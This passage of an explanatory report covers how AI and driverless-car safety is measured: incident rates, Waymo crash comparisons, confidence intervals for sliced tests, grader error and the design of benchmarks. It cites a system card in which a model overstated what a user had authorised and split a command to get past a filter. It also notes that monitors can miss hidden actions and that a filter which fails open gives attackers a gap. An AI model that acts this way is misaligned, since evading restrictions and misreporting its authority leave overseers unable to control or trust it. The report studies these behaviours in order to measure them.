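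- Its automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. In a retrospective test with that extra context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

A gradual release is probably the most useful of these for separating a real decline from ordinary variation, because Anthropic can compare users with and without a change during the same week. Anthropic would still need to compare resumed sessions separately to find a bug like the one in March.

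### What "always on" can mean for a safeguard

A claim that a safety filter is "always on" is hard to interpret. It could mean that the filter's software is running, that every response passes through it, or that it still catches what it caught in testing. A filter can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Google's work on availability and Anthropic's postmortem suggest these distinctions, though neither deals with safety filters.

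Users can learn little about the filter from the service's own uptime. If the filter crashes and the developer lets responses through unchecked, users notice nothing and uptime stays at 100%. If the developer instead blocks responses until the filter recovers, uptime falls. A company that judged its engineers only by uptime would therefore reward the more dangerous choice.

The pattern of failures also matters differently for a safeguard than for an office application. Suppose a filter is available 99.72% of the time over a quarter, on a service that sends 10 million responses a day and lets them through when the filter is down. On average, about 28,000 responses a day go unchecked. If the filter fails for ten seconds every hour, an ordinary user will hardly ever be affected, but an attacker whose software keeps resending a request can get through every hour. A single six-hour outage would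 give the same availability and a longer period to attack, but it would happen only once in the quarter. Short gaps, which Hauer and colleagues consider a minor nuisance in an office application, may therefore be worse for a safeguard than one long outage.

A filter could also run on every response but work less well in some sessions. For example, it may need the earlier messages in a conversation to recognise a dangerous request, and a bug could delete those messages after an hour's pause. Its log would still show that it had checked 100% of responses, and it would still pass tests run in new conversations. To find the fault, testers would have to repeat those tests in resumed conversations, using the public version of the product.

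## What do incident counts and rates show, and what do they miss?

An incident is an event that someone records because it caused harm or could have. Unlike test scores, incident statistics describe what happened when people used a system. The simplest one is a count. Dividing the count by the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened, gives a rate:

incident rate = number of incidents ÷ exposure

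Exposure can be measured in miles, users, conversations or completions (single outputs from a model). Driverless cars have the best exposure data of any AI system, so most of the evidence here comes from them.

### When the count and the rate disagree

Suppose a chatbot's developer records serious incidents for three years.

| | Conversations | Incidents | Incidents per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
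| Year 1 | 1 billion | 100 | 100 |
| Year 2 | 4 billion | 200 | 50 |
| Year 3 | 0.6 billion | 90 | 150 |

In the second year, incidents doubled but the risk per conversation halved, because people had four times as many conversations with the chatbot. That year was the worst for the public as a whole because it had the most incidents. The third year had the fewest incidents, but it was the worst for each user because the risk per conversation was highest.

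Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, estimated that by March its cars had been in 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*). By June, Waymo put the difference at 841 crashes over 271.3 million miles, again 82%. These figures imply that its total number of injury crashes rose from about 155 to about 183 in three months, while the rate stayed at roughly 0.7 per million miles.

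A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A taxi company counts every crash involving one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous.

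### How Waymo arrives at 82%

Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and official mileage estimates from the same counties. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* how the company matches the two sets of data by vehicle type, road type and location. The comparison excludes freeways.

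Waymo then weights the human crash rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

| | Waymo's miles, millions | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
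| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| *All five* | *271.3* | *0.67* | *3.77* | *82%* |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but about 59% of the crashes avoided, because its human benchmark crash rate is high. In the other four cities together, the reduction is about 73%. The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the benchmark rate, but in 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected. These counts include crashes that the other driver caused.

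Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would be about 74%. The allowance probably doesn't exaggerate the benefit much, though, because the reduction is also 82% for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and Waymo makes no such allowance for those. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Driving late at night is generally riskier, so the comparison could be biased if Waymo's cars do more or less of it than human drivers do.

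The 82% also combines years of driving on different software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warns that today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo answers that recent miles make up a growing share of the total and that shorter periods would give less certain results.

### What independent researchers found

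The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports on automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or occurred under human control, along with two that had incomplete descriptions, which left 736.

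They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of the crashes met or might have met that standard. Comparing all 736 with police-reported human crashes would have made the automated vehicles look several times as dangerous as they were.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) shows that the gap in police-reportable crashes varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher.

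The Austin figure means very little. According to Collision Repair Mag, it covers only about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would have had about two crashes at the study's average rate. The San Francisco figure is harder to dismiss, since Waymo reports a 90% reduction there. IIHS also counted less serious crashes, studied earlier years, and compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the districts its cars use most. Both IIHS and Waymo found that Waymo's cars crash less often in San Francisco, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the comparison.

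Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injury rates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the automated vehicle, which leaves fewer people to injure. Among crashes above a severity threshold, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

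Jang measured injuries per crash rather than per mile, so the 42% can't be read as a share of Waymo's 82%. Empty cars do reduce injuries, but not through better driving. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so empty cars can't explain the fall in airbag crashes.

### Why California barred Waymo from freeways

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in which Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones: one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in Phoenix, then seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software on all 3,871 affected vehicles in June and began returning to freeways.

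On 5 November, three more Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department's spokesperson as saying that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

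The 82% figure is compatible with the ban because it covers only surface streets and counts only crashes. It excludes freeway events and cases where a car drives past a road crew without hitting anyone.

Even if all 16 freeway entries into construction zones had caused injury crashes, including them would hardly have changed Waymo's average. The reduction in injury crashes would have fallen from 82% to about 81%. If all the injuries had been serious, however, the reduction in serious-injury crashes would have fallen from 95% to about 67%, because that figure is based on only about three crashes.

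Miles are also a poor measure of exposure for this kind of failure. A car can enter a closed lane only where there is one, so the relevant exposure is the number of times Waymo's cars approached a freeway closure. If seven of the eight cars that reached the closures on 18 May drove in, the software had a severe fault, but if it was seven of 7,000, the fault was rare. The recall report doesn't give the number of cars that reached the closures.

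Millions of miles without school buses or floods likewise provide no evidence about the faults behind two other Waymo recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on before it had finished signalling. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

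The 13 construction-zone entries were also clustered on three days, which the six-month average of about two a month hides. Waymo's cars run similar software, so a road layout that causes an error in one may cause the same error in others. Thirteen human drivers would be less likely to make the same mistake in the same place. A regulator could reasonably count these events as 13 incidents or as three, but should know which count it is using.

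California's response applied only to the roads where the problem occurred. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, where the crash statistics apply and are favourable.

### Freeway miles and city miles

Mixing road types can make a system look safer than it is. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) report that the US death rate per mile was 2.7 times as high on surface streets as on freeways in 2023. Freeways also differed by city, and the injury crash rate on Atlanta's was nearly 3.5 times that on Phoenix's. Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, calculated separate benchmarks for human drivers on the two kinds of road, for researchers to use once driverless cars had driven enough freeway miles.

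For years, Tesla compared the distance between crashes for cars using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, with a US average for all roads. The comparison drew criticism because drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways.

Suppose people crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million miles on other roads, and drive equally far on both. Their average is 2.5 crashes per million miles. A system that crashes at the same rate as people on each kind of road, but does 90% of its driving on highways, would average 1.3. It would appear to prevent 48% of crashes, but only because it drives a larger share of its miles on highways.

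In late 2025, Tesla began publishing a separate comparison for non-highway driving with its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The comparison partly answers the criticism, but a human driver still supervises the system and can take over when it handles a situation badly. Tesla's figures therefore reflect the combined performance of car and driver, unlike Waymo's, which cover cars with nobody at the wheel.

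Distance between crashes is also a confusing unit. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes halves the number of crashes, but the same 250,000-mile gain from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by only a quarter.

### When the exposure is unknown

US rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles those vehicles drive. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish enough mileage data.

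Jang avoided the problem by comparing types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data. In rear-end crashes above the severity threshold, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about one-eighth as often as another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two were equally common. This is good evidence about how driverless cars crash, but it can't be used to estimate their crash rate.

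Even a mandatory reporting system gives unreliable counts. Companies filed 3,773 reports, which Jang reduced to 2,668 distinct incidents on public roads with the automation engaged. NHTSA changed its reporting threshold in June 2025 to exclude more minor events, so a fall in reports after that date could come from the new rule rather than safer cars. The companies' written descriptions also omit important facts. Jang had a language model judge from these descriptions which crashes people would have reported to the police. It wrongly rejected 46% of the crashes for which another part of the form named a police agency, because the description never mentioned the police.

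Public databases of AI incidents have weaker data still. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports that people submit and editors review, with several reports of one event grouped together. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find and classify news articles. In both cases, someone has to notice a harm, connect it to AI and publish an account of it before it can become an entry. The number of entries is therefore

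recorded incidents = exposure × risk per use × share of incidents that get recorded

If use grows by 50% in a year and the share of incidents recorded grows by 20%, perhaps because journalists become more interested in AI, the recorded total rises by 80% even if the risk per use stays the same. A change in either database's total between 2025 and 2026 therefore can't show by itself whether AI became more or less dangerous to use. Neither database has a figure for worldwide exposure, and no single figure would suit deepfakes, chatbots and driverless cars.

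The share of incidents recorded also varies by type of harm. A fake video of a politician is public from the start, while bad medical advice in a private conversation may never reach a reporter, and a company may keep quiet about an agent that deleted its files. Differences between categories can therefore reflect news coverage more than how much harm people suffer. Entries can also range in size from a single injury to a faulty system that affected thousands of people.

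Incident databases are more useful for learning which kinds of failure have happened and how. One well-documented case proves that a failure is possible, and several similar cases can suggest what to test. A database's total can also give a rough minimum for the number of incidents, if editors or software have removed duplicates and false reports.

### Fewer than 0.01% of completions

AI developers have much better exposure data for their own systems, because they can count every completion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model sometimes overstated what a user had authorised or worked around a restriction to finish a task, for example by splitting a command into pieces to get past a filter.

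The limit of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, would allow up to 1,000 such actions daily at 10 million completions a day. The card gives only an upper limit, so the true number could be far lower. Readers would need the numbers of both events and completions to tell.

A completion is also a small unit for an agent, which may produce hundreds of them during one task. Suppose that Anthropic monitored 1 million completions from 5,000 sessions of 200 completions each, and found 100 unwanted actions. That is one action per 10,000 completions, but the share of sessions with an unwanted action could be anywhere from 0.02%, if all 100 occurred in one session, to 2%, if each occurred in a different session.

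| What the reader counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Completions | 0.01% |
| Sessions, if every action was in a different session | 2% |
| Sessions, if each affected session had ten actions | 0.2% |
| Completions in which a restriction stood in the model's way, if that was one in 1,000 | 10% |

The rate in the last row has a problem similar to the one with freeway closures. Most completions give the model no reason to evade a restriction, so including them lowers the rate. A company that relies on restrictions to contain an agent needs to know how often the agent evades a restriction that blocks its task.

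Clustering also affects how a developer should respond. A hundred unwanted actions spread over 100 users suggest a general tendency in the model, while the same number at one customer may come from an unusual tool or instruction. Sessions with several unwanted actions are also worth examining closely, because the later actions may build on the first.

The rate includes only actions that the monitoring caught. If it caught half of them, the true rate would be twice as high. The measured rate could also fall because a model became better at hiding its actions. Anthropic found the behaviour less common than in the earlier Mythos 5, which is encouraging if the monitoring was equally sensitive and the two models did similar work.

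The limit doesn't distinguish between a model that reads a harmless file despite a restriction and one that switches off a safety check. The card's descriptions of particular behaviours help, but a count at each level of severity would make the rate much easier to interpret.

### One grave event among many small ones

Incident totals consist mostly of minor incidents. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

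Averaging severity can be even more misleading. Suppose a company records 999 scratches, each with a severity of 1, and one death, with a severity of 1,000. The average severity is about 2. The next year it again records one death, but it records 1,999 scratches because its staff report them more diligently. The average falls to about 1.5, although the company is no safer. The incident count doubles, so the company looks more dangerous even though only its reporting has changed.

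Counting the incidents at or above each level of severity avoids both errors. In the example, the number of deaths stays at one, however many scratches there are. Waymo reports "serious injury or worse" because if a change in its cars turned serious injuries into deaths, a count of serious injuries alone would fall and the cars would seem safer.

Minor incidents can still give early warning of serious ones, but only when the two have similar causes. Scanlon and colleagues found that fatal crashes were more likely than police-reported crashes in general to involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or vehicles travelling in opposite directions. They caution that performance in low-severity crashes may not predict performance in severe ones. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because its cars haven't driven far enough to give a statistically reliable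 result.

The most serious incidents usually need to be investigated individually as well as counted. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Each would add one to a count of crashes, the same as a crash that only dented a bumper, but Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to shut down driverless programmes.

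## How finely can a safety metric be divided before noise takes over?

Dividing a safety metric more finely leaves fewer measurements in each slice, so chance affects each result more. A developer could reasonably object that the results in a table of 200 small slices would mostly reflect chance. This objection is strongest when failures are rare, because a perfect score on a small slice is then very weak evidence of safety.

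### What a clean test proves

A model that fails with probability p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent trials in a row. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

3 ÷ n

A test of 1,000 prompts with no failures therefore puts the failure rate below about 0.3%, at least for prompts like those in the test. If the prompts are split equally into 20 categories, each has only 50, and the bound for any one category rises to 6%.

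| Claim | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time overall | 3,000 |
| The same in each of 20 categories | 60,000 |
| The same in each category in each of 10 languages | 600,000 |

Checking 600,000 responses at one minute each would take a person 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. As with hourly matching of electricity, the expense could discourage companies from taking part. Expert work costs far more. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a test of contract understanding for which law students and attorneys labelled 510 documents at an estimated cost of about $2 million. Importance sampling can reduce the number of answers needed for each prompt, but it doesn't supply new prompts.

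Even a very safe model would be unlikely to pass all 200 slices without a failure. A model that failed once in 10,000 responses, ten times better than the claim requires, would still fail about 60 times in 600,000 trials. To have a 95% chance of no failures, it would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 12 million responses. Testers could allow one failure per slice, but they would need about 4,700 trials in each instead of 3,000.

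The rule also limits how many slices a test can support. A developer with 10,000 prompts who wants to show a failure rate below 1% in every slice needs at least 300 prompts in each, which allows 33 slices at most.

High failure rates take much less data to detect. OpenAI's August 2025 model broke the rules in 73% of responses to the company's mental health test. Even with 50 prompts, that estimate would be accurate to within about 12 percentage points, which is more than enough to show a serious problem. A small slice may be too noisy to be called safe, but that doesn't justify leaving it out when it fails most of the time.

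### False alarms among many slices

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in each of 200 slices, and testers send 50 prompts per slice. The chance of three or more failures in a slice is 1.4%, so about three slices will show a failure rate of 6% or more, even though none is worse than the others.

| Slices, with 50 trials each | Average failure rate of the worst slice | Chance that at least one slice shows 6% or more |
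|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 4.2% | 24% |
| 200 | 6.5% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 7.9% | almost 100% |

The worst slice looks worse as the number of slices grows, even if the model stays the same. A company that tests 20 categories will therefore tend to report a better score for its worst category than an equally safe rival that tests 200. With 200 slices, requiring at least 95% safe responses in every slice would reject this model 94% of the time.

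Noise can also hide a bad slice. A slice with a true failure rate of 5% will still show fewer than three failures in 54% of tests.

### Error bars for small slices

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions, 95% of such ranges contain the true value. The usual formula for a failure rate p measured in n trials is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If there are no failures, this gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if the testers were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to about 7% when a test of 50 cases finds no failures. They also warn that a large benchmark can have very small categories. FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three problems.

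Better formulas still assume that the prompts are unrelated. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this assumption with a small mathematics model and school problems generated from templates. The score's standard deviation across repeated tests was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals were hardly wider in the second case, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

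Statisticians correct for related items with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of problems per template and ρ is the correlation between results on problems from the same template. With m = 10 and Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the design effect is about 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect brought their coverage back to between 93% and 98%. Estimating ρ requires a separate pilot test on other templates, because ten templates give too little information about how much templates vary. The correction was too weak for pass@16, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates.

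A developer could reach 600,000 prompts cheaply by having a model write ten variants of each of 60,000 requests. If results for variants of the same request were as closely correlated as Qiu's, they would be worth only about 78,000 independent trials. But variants of harmful requests may be less alike, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could greatly change its risk. In Qiu's data, results for programming tasks from the same software project were only weakly correlated (ρ of about 0.04). Testers therefore have to measure the correlation for their own prompts.

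The right interval also depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the population.

### Correcting and retesting

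A slice with three failures in 50 has a Wilson interval of about 2% to 16%, which excludes the true rate of 1% in the earlier example. An interval that is sound by itself can still mislead a tester who looks through 200 of them for the worst. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives the standard illustration, in which 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

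The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. For 200 slices, 5% becomes 0.025% per slice, and testers can flag a slice only after at least five failures in 50.

| Failures in 50 needed to flag a slice | Expected false alarms in 200 slices that fail 1% of the time | Chance of flagging a slice that fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 72% |
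| 3 | 3 | 46% |
| 5 (Bonferroni) | 0.03 | 10% |

The correction removes nearly all false alarms but misses the bad slice nine times in ten. A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged slices that are false alarms. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates audits of 26 groups at once and evaluates methods by both their false flags and the violations they miss. Reporting only the false flags can make a safety test look rigorous even when it misses most of the problems.

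Retesting suspicious slices on fresh prompts is often a better use of money than testing every slice thoroughly. Testers could flag every slice with two or more failures, which would be about 18 slices, and send 1,000 new prompts to each. With the original 10,000 prompts, that makes about 28,000 trials, compared with 200,000 for testing every slice as thoroughly. In the retest, an ordinary slice will rarely show a failure rate above 2%, and the bad one will rarely show a rate below 3%. Testers have to leave out the first-round results because they used them to choose the slices. The bad slice still has a 28% chance of not being flagged in the first round.

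In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show that apparent patterns in a model's errors can disappear when tested. They searched 115 questions about documents for kinds of question on which Claude Haiku 4.5 made unusually many or few errors. In one analysis, 20 of 34 candidate properties were associated with a difference in error rates of at least ten percentage points. The researchers then shuffled the properties among the questions to see what differences chance alone could produce, and only one candidate stood out. Its difference was 36 points in the first half of the data but 5 points in the second, too small to confirm the pattern.

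The method did find real patterns when they were large. In a set of 160 questions that the researchers built themselves, the model failed on 65% of those that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. But in simulations with samples this small, the method confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points, depending on the test, for the method to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Finding no confirmed pattern in a small test is therefore weak evidence that the model fails equally often on all kinds of question. Standard corrections did about as well as the new method on the real data and gave fewer false alarms when there was no real difference.

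### Borrowing strength from other slices

Partial pooling starts from the idea that results in other slices are evidence about this one. It moves each slice's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it furthest where there is least data. A simple version is

pooled estimate = (x + k × m) ÷ (n + k)

where x is the number of failures in the slice, n is its number of trials and m is the overall failure rate. The weight k works like k extra trials at the average rate. It depends on how much the true rates differ between slices:

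k = m(1 − m) ÷ s² − 1

where s is the standard deviation of the true slice rates, which testers estimate from how far the results spread beyond what chance would produce. If m is 1% and s is 0.7 percentage points, k is about 200.

| Failures and trials | Observed rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 3 of 50 | 6% | 2.0% |
| 30 of 500 | 6% | 4.6% |
| 300 of 5,000 | 6% | 5.8% |

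Three failures in 50 trials is a rate of 6%, but it could easily be bad luck, so the estimate falls to (3 + 2) ÷ (50 + 200), or 2%. If the same 6% came from 5,000 trials, the estimate would fall only to about 5.8%. A slice with no failures in 50 trials gets an estimate of 0.8% rather than zero. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies a fuller version of this model to benchmarks whose tasks have unequal numbers of questions.

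Gelman and colleagues argue that partial pooling largely removes the need for corrections such as Bonferroni's, because it makes extreme estimates less extreme, while those corrections only widen the intervals around them. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) offers some support from medicine, citing evidence from identical clinical trials that pooled estimates for subgroups of patients can predict results better than separate ones.

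Pooling is still uncommon in AI testing, according to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*. In its test of agents, pooled estimates of reasoning's effect were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling groups of related results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) pooled results across five tasks in a trial of whether AI helps beginners. *DEPART* (2026) used pooling to compare languages when many language-benchmark combinations had only one trial.

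Pooling can hide a group that really is worse. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, publishes death rates after heart attacks for individual hospitals. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) examined Medicare's model with data on 377,615 cases at 4,289 hospitals. The model moved small hospitals' estimated death rates towards the national average of about 15%, because each had too few patients to keep its estimate far from that average. But small hospitals as a group had clearly higher death rates, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were. When the researchers instead moved each hospital's estimate towards those of hospitals of similar size, the model made better predictions on later data.

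The same problem could affect rare languages. Suppose that ten of the 200 slices are rare languages with 50 prompts each, and the model fails on 20 of those 500 prompts, or 4%. The pooled estimates for these languages would average 1.6%, which implies only eight failures. Comparing a group's total estimated failures with its actual failures would expose the error, and pooling the rare languages with one another would reduce it. Both steps depend on someone suspecting that the group is different.

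### When the grader fails more often than the model

When failures are rare, a grader's false alarms can easily outnumber them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relation

observed failure rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. If the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 1%, a true failure rate of 0.1% is measured as 1.09%, and more than nine in ten flags are mistakes. A slice with five times the true failure rate, 0.5%, is measured as 1.45%, which is only a third higher.

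People could check the roughly 6,500 responses flagged in a test of 600,000, but they would not see the failures that the grader missed. Both Feng and colleagues and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead use a small set of human labels to estimate the grader's errors, then correct the result of the large automatic test. This works well for common failures but poorly for very rare ones. With human labels for 1,000 acceptable responses, an FPR of 1% is uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points, which is six times the failure rate that the test is meant to measure.

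A single correction for grader error may not work for every slice either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic graders with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy varied with the attack, the model under test and the category of harm. On average, they did only slightly better than chance. Graders should do better on ordinary responses, because these were unusually difficult: another automatic grader had already flagged all of them as harmful. But if accuracy varies by category, some of the measured differences between categories come from the grader, and measuring its errors separately in each category would again multiply the number of human labels needed.

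### Slices nobody defined

All these methods start with a list of slices, and a failure can fall outside all of them. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes slice finding, the automatic search for groups of cases where a model does badly. Early methods could find only groups described by labels already attached to the data, such as topic or length.

Newer methods group the failures themselves. *ProbeLLM* (2026) collects a model's failures, groups similar ones and has a language model describe what each group has in common, using similar cases that the tested model got right to show where the weakness stops. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduces the human work by choosing which errors a person should examine. On several slices of a toxic-comment detection test, it achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels.

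Finding groups can also reduce the number of tasks needed for testing. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 2,664 tasks by which of 18 models failed them. Fifty tasks chosen using these groups ranked the models with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks. If there were no ties, about 90% of model pairs were in the right order, instead of 67%. Saban also found a gap of 73 to 100 percentage points between attack success rates from a language-model grader and those from running the attacks on agents, so a method that groups failures may group the grader's mistakes instead.

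Automatic search makes false alarms much more likely because it can check so many groups. Twenty yes-or-no properties, taken three at a time, define 9,120 possible groups. In Repantis and colleagues' document test, an existing search tool found a group with a 93% error rate, defined by three properties. The researchers confirmed none of the individual properties they tested, but the combination could still be a real problem. Testing new questions that fit the same combination would settle this.

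### Small groups and privacy

Dividing real users' data into small groups can expose individuals. If an employer's report on staff chatbot use shows that one person in a team of four triggered a suicide safeguard, colleagues may be able to guess who it was. Deleting the team's row doesn't help if the report still shows one case among all 60 employees and none among the 56 outside that team.

A minimum group size reduces the risk, but it also removes the small groups that an average is most likely to hide. Developers can partly avoid this conflict by testing small groups' languages and topics with invented prompts, which don't come from real users. They would still miss failures that depend on how people in those groups use the system.

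### Tuning to the published slices

Once a slice has a published score, developers have a reason to improve that score in particular, perhaps by training on similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safety filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The filter with the highest overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored only 6.5 points lower. Training on public tests could explain the large gap, but the new prompts were also harder because they hid the harmful purpose in a plausible context.

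Where the old and new prompts were more alike, the effect was small. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updated a public safety benchmark from 2024 and compared English scores on the two versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 0.05, and GPT-4o's and Grok 4.3's fell by 0.02. These models' safety scores don't seem to depend much on familiarity with the old prompts. GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions. On the new one, however, a separate moderation system blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model, so that score is little evidence of the model's own safety.

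## What granularity should commitments and benchmarks specify?

Testing every group of cases every hour would cost too much and raise too many false alarms, so anyone who writes a safety commitment has to choose how finely to measure. US air-quality regulators have faced the same choice for decades, and their limits offer an example for AI safety commitments.

### The four parts of an air-quality limit

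Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the limits on air pollutants. Its health limits must leave "an adequate margin of safety", even for people at higher risk, such as those with asthma. Every limit has four parts: an indicator (the pollutant), an averaging time (the window), a form (the statistic that summarises the windows) and a level (the threshold). These are five of the health limits in EPA's *NAAQS Table*, which lists the National Ambient Air Quality Standards.

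| Indicator | Averaging time | Form | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 1 year | Mean, averaged over three years | 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre |
| Fine particles | 24 hours | 98th percentile, averaged over three years | 35 micrograms per cubic metre |
| Sulphur dioxide | 1 hour | 99th percentile of each day's highest hour, averaged over three years | 75 parts per billion (ppb) |
| Carbon monoxide | 8 hours | Above the level no more than once a year | 9 parts per million |
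| Lead | 3 months, rolling | Never above the level | 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre |

EPA sets two limits on fine particles because both long and short exposures harm people. Its *Final Rule to Strengthen the National Air Quality Health Standard* (2024) explains that the limits "work together".

| | Days and concentration | Annual mean | 98th percentile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 365 days at 12 | 12 | 12 | Breaks the annual limit |
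| Town B | 350 days at 5, 15 days at 100 | 8.9 | 100 | Breaks the 24-hour limit |
| Town C | 358 days at 5, 7 days at 200 | 8.7 | 5 | Meets both |

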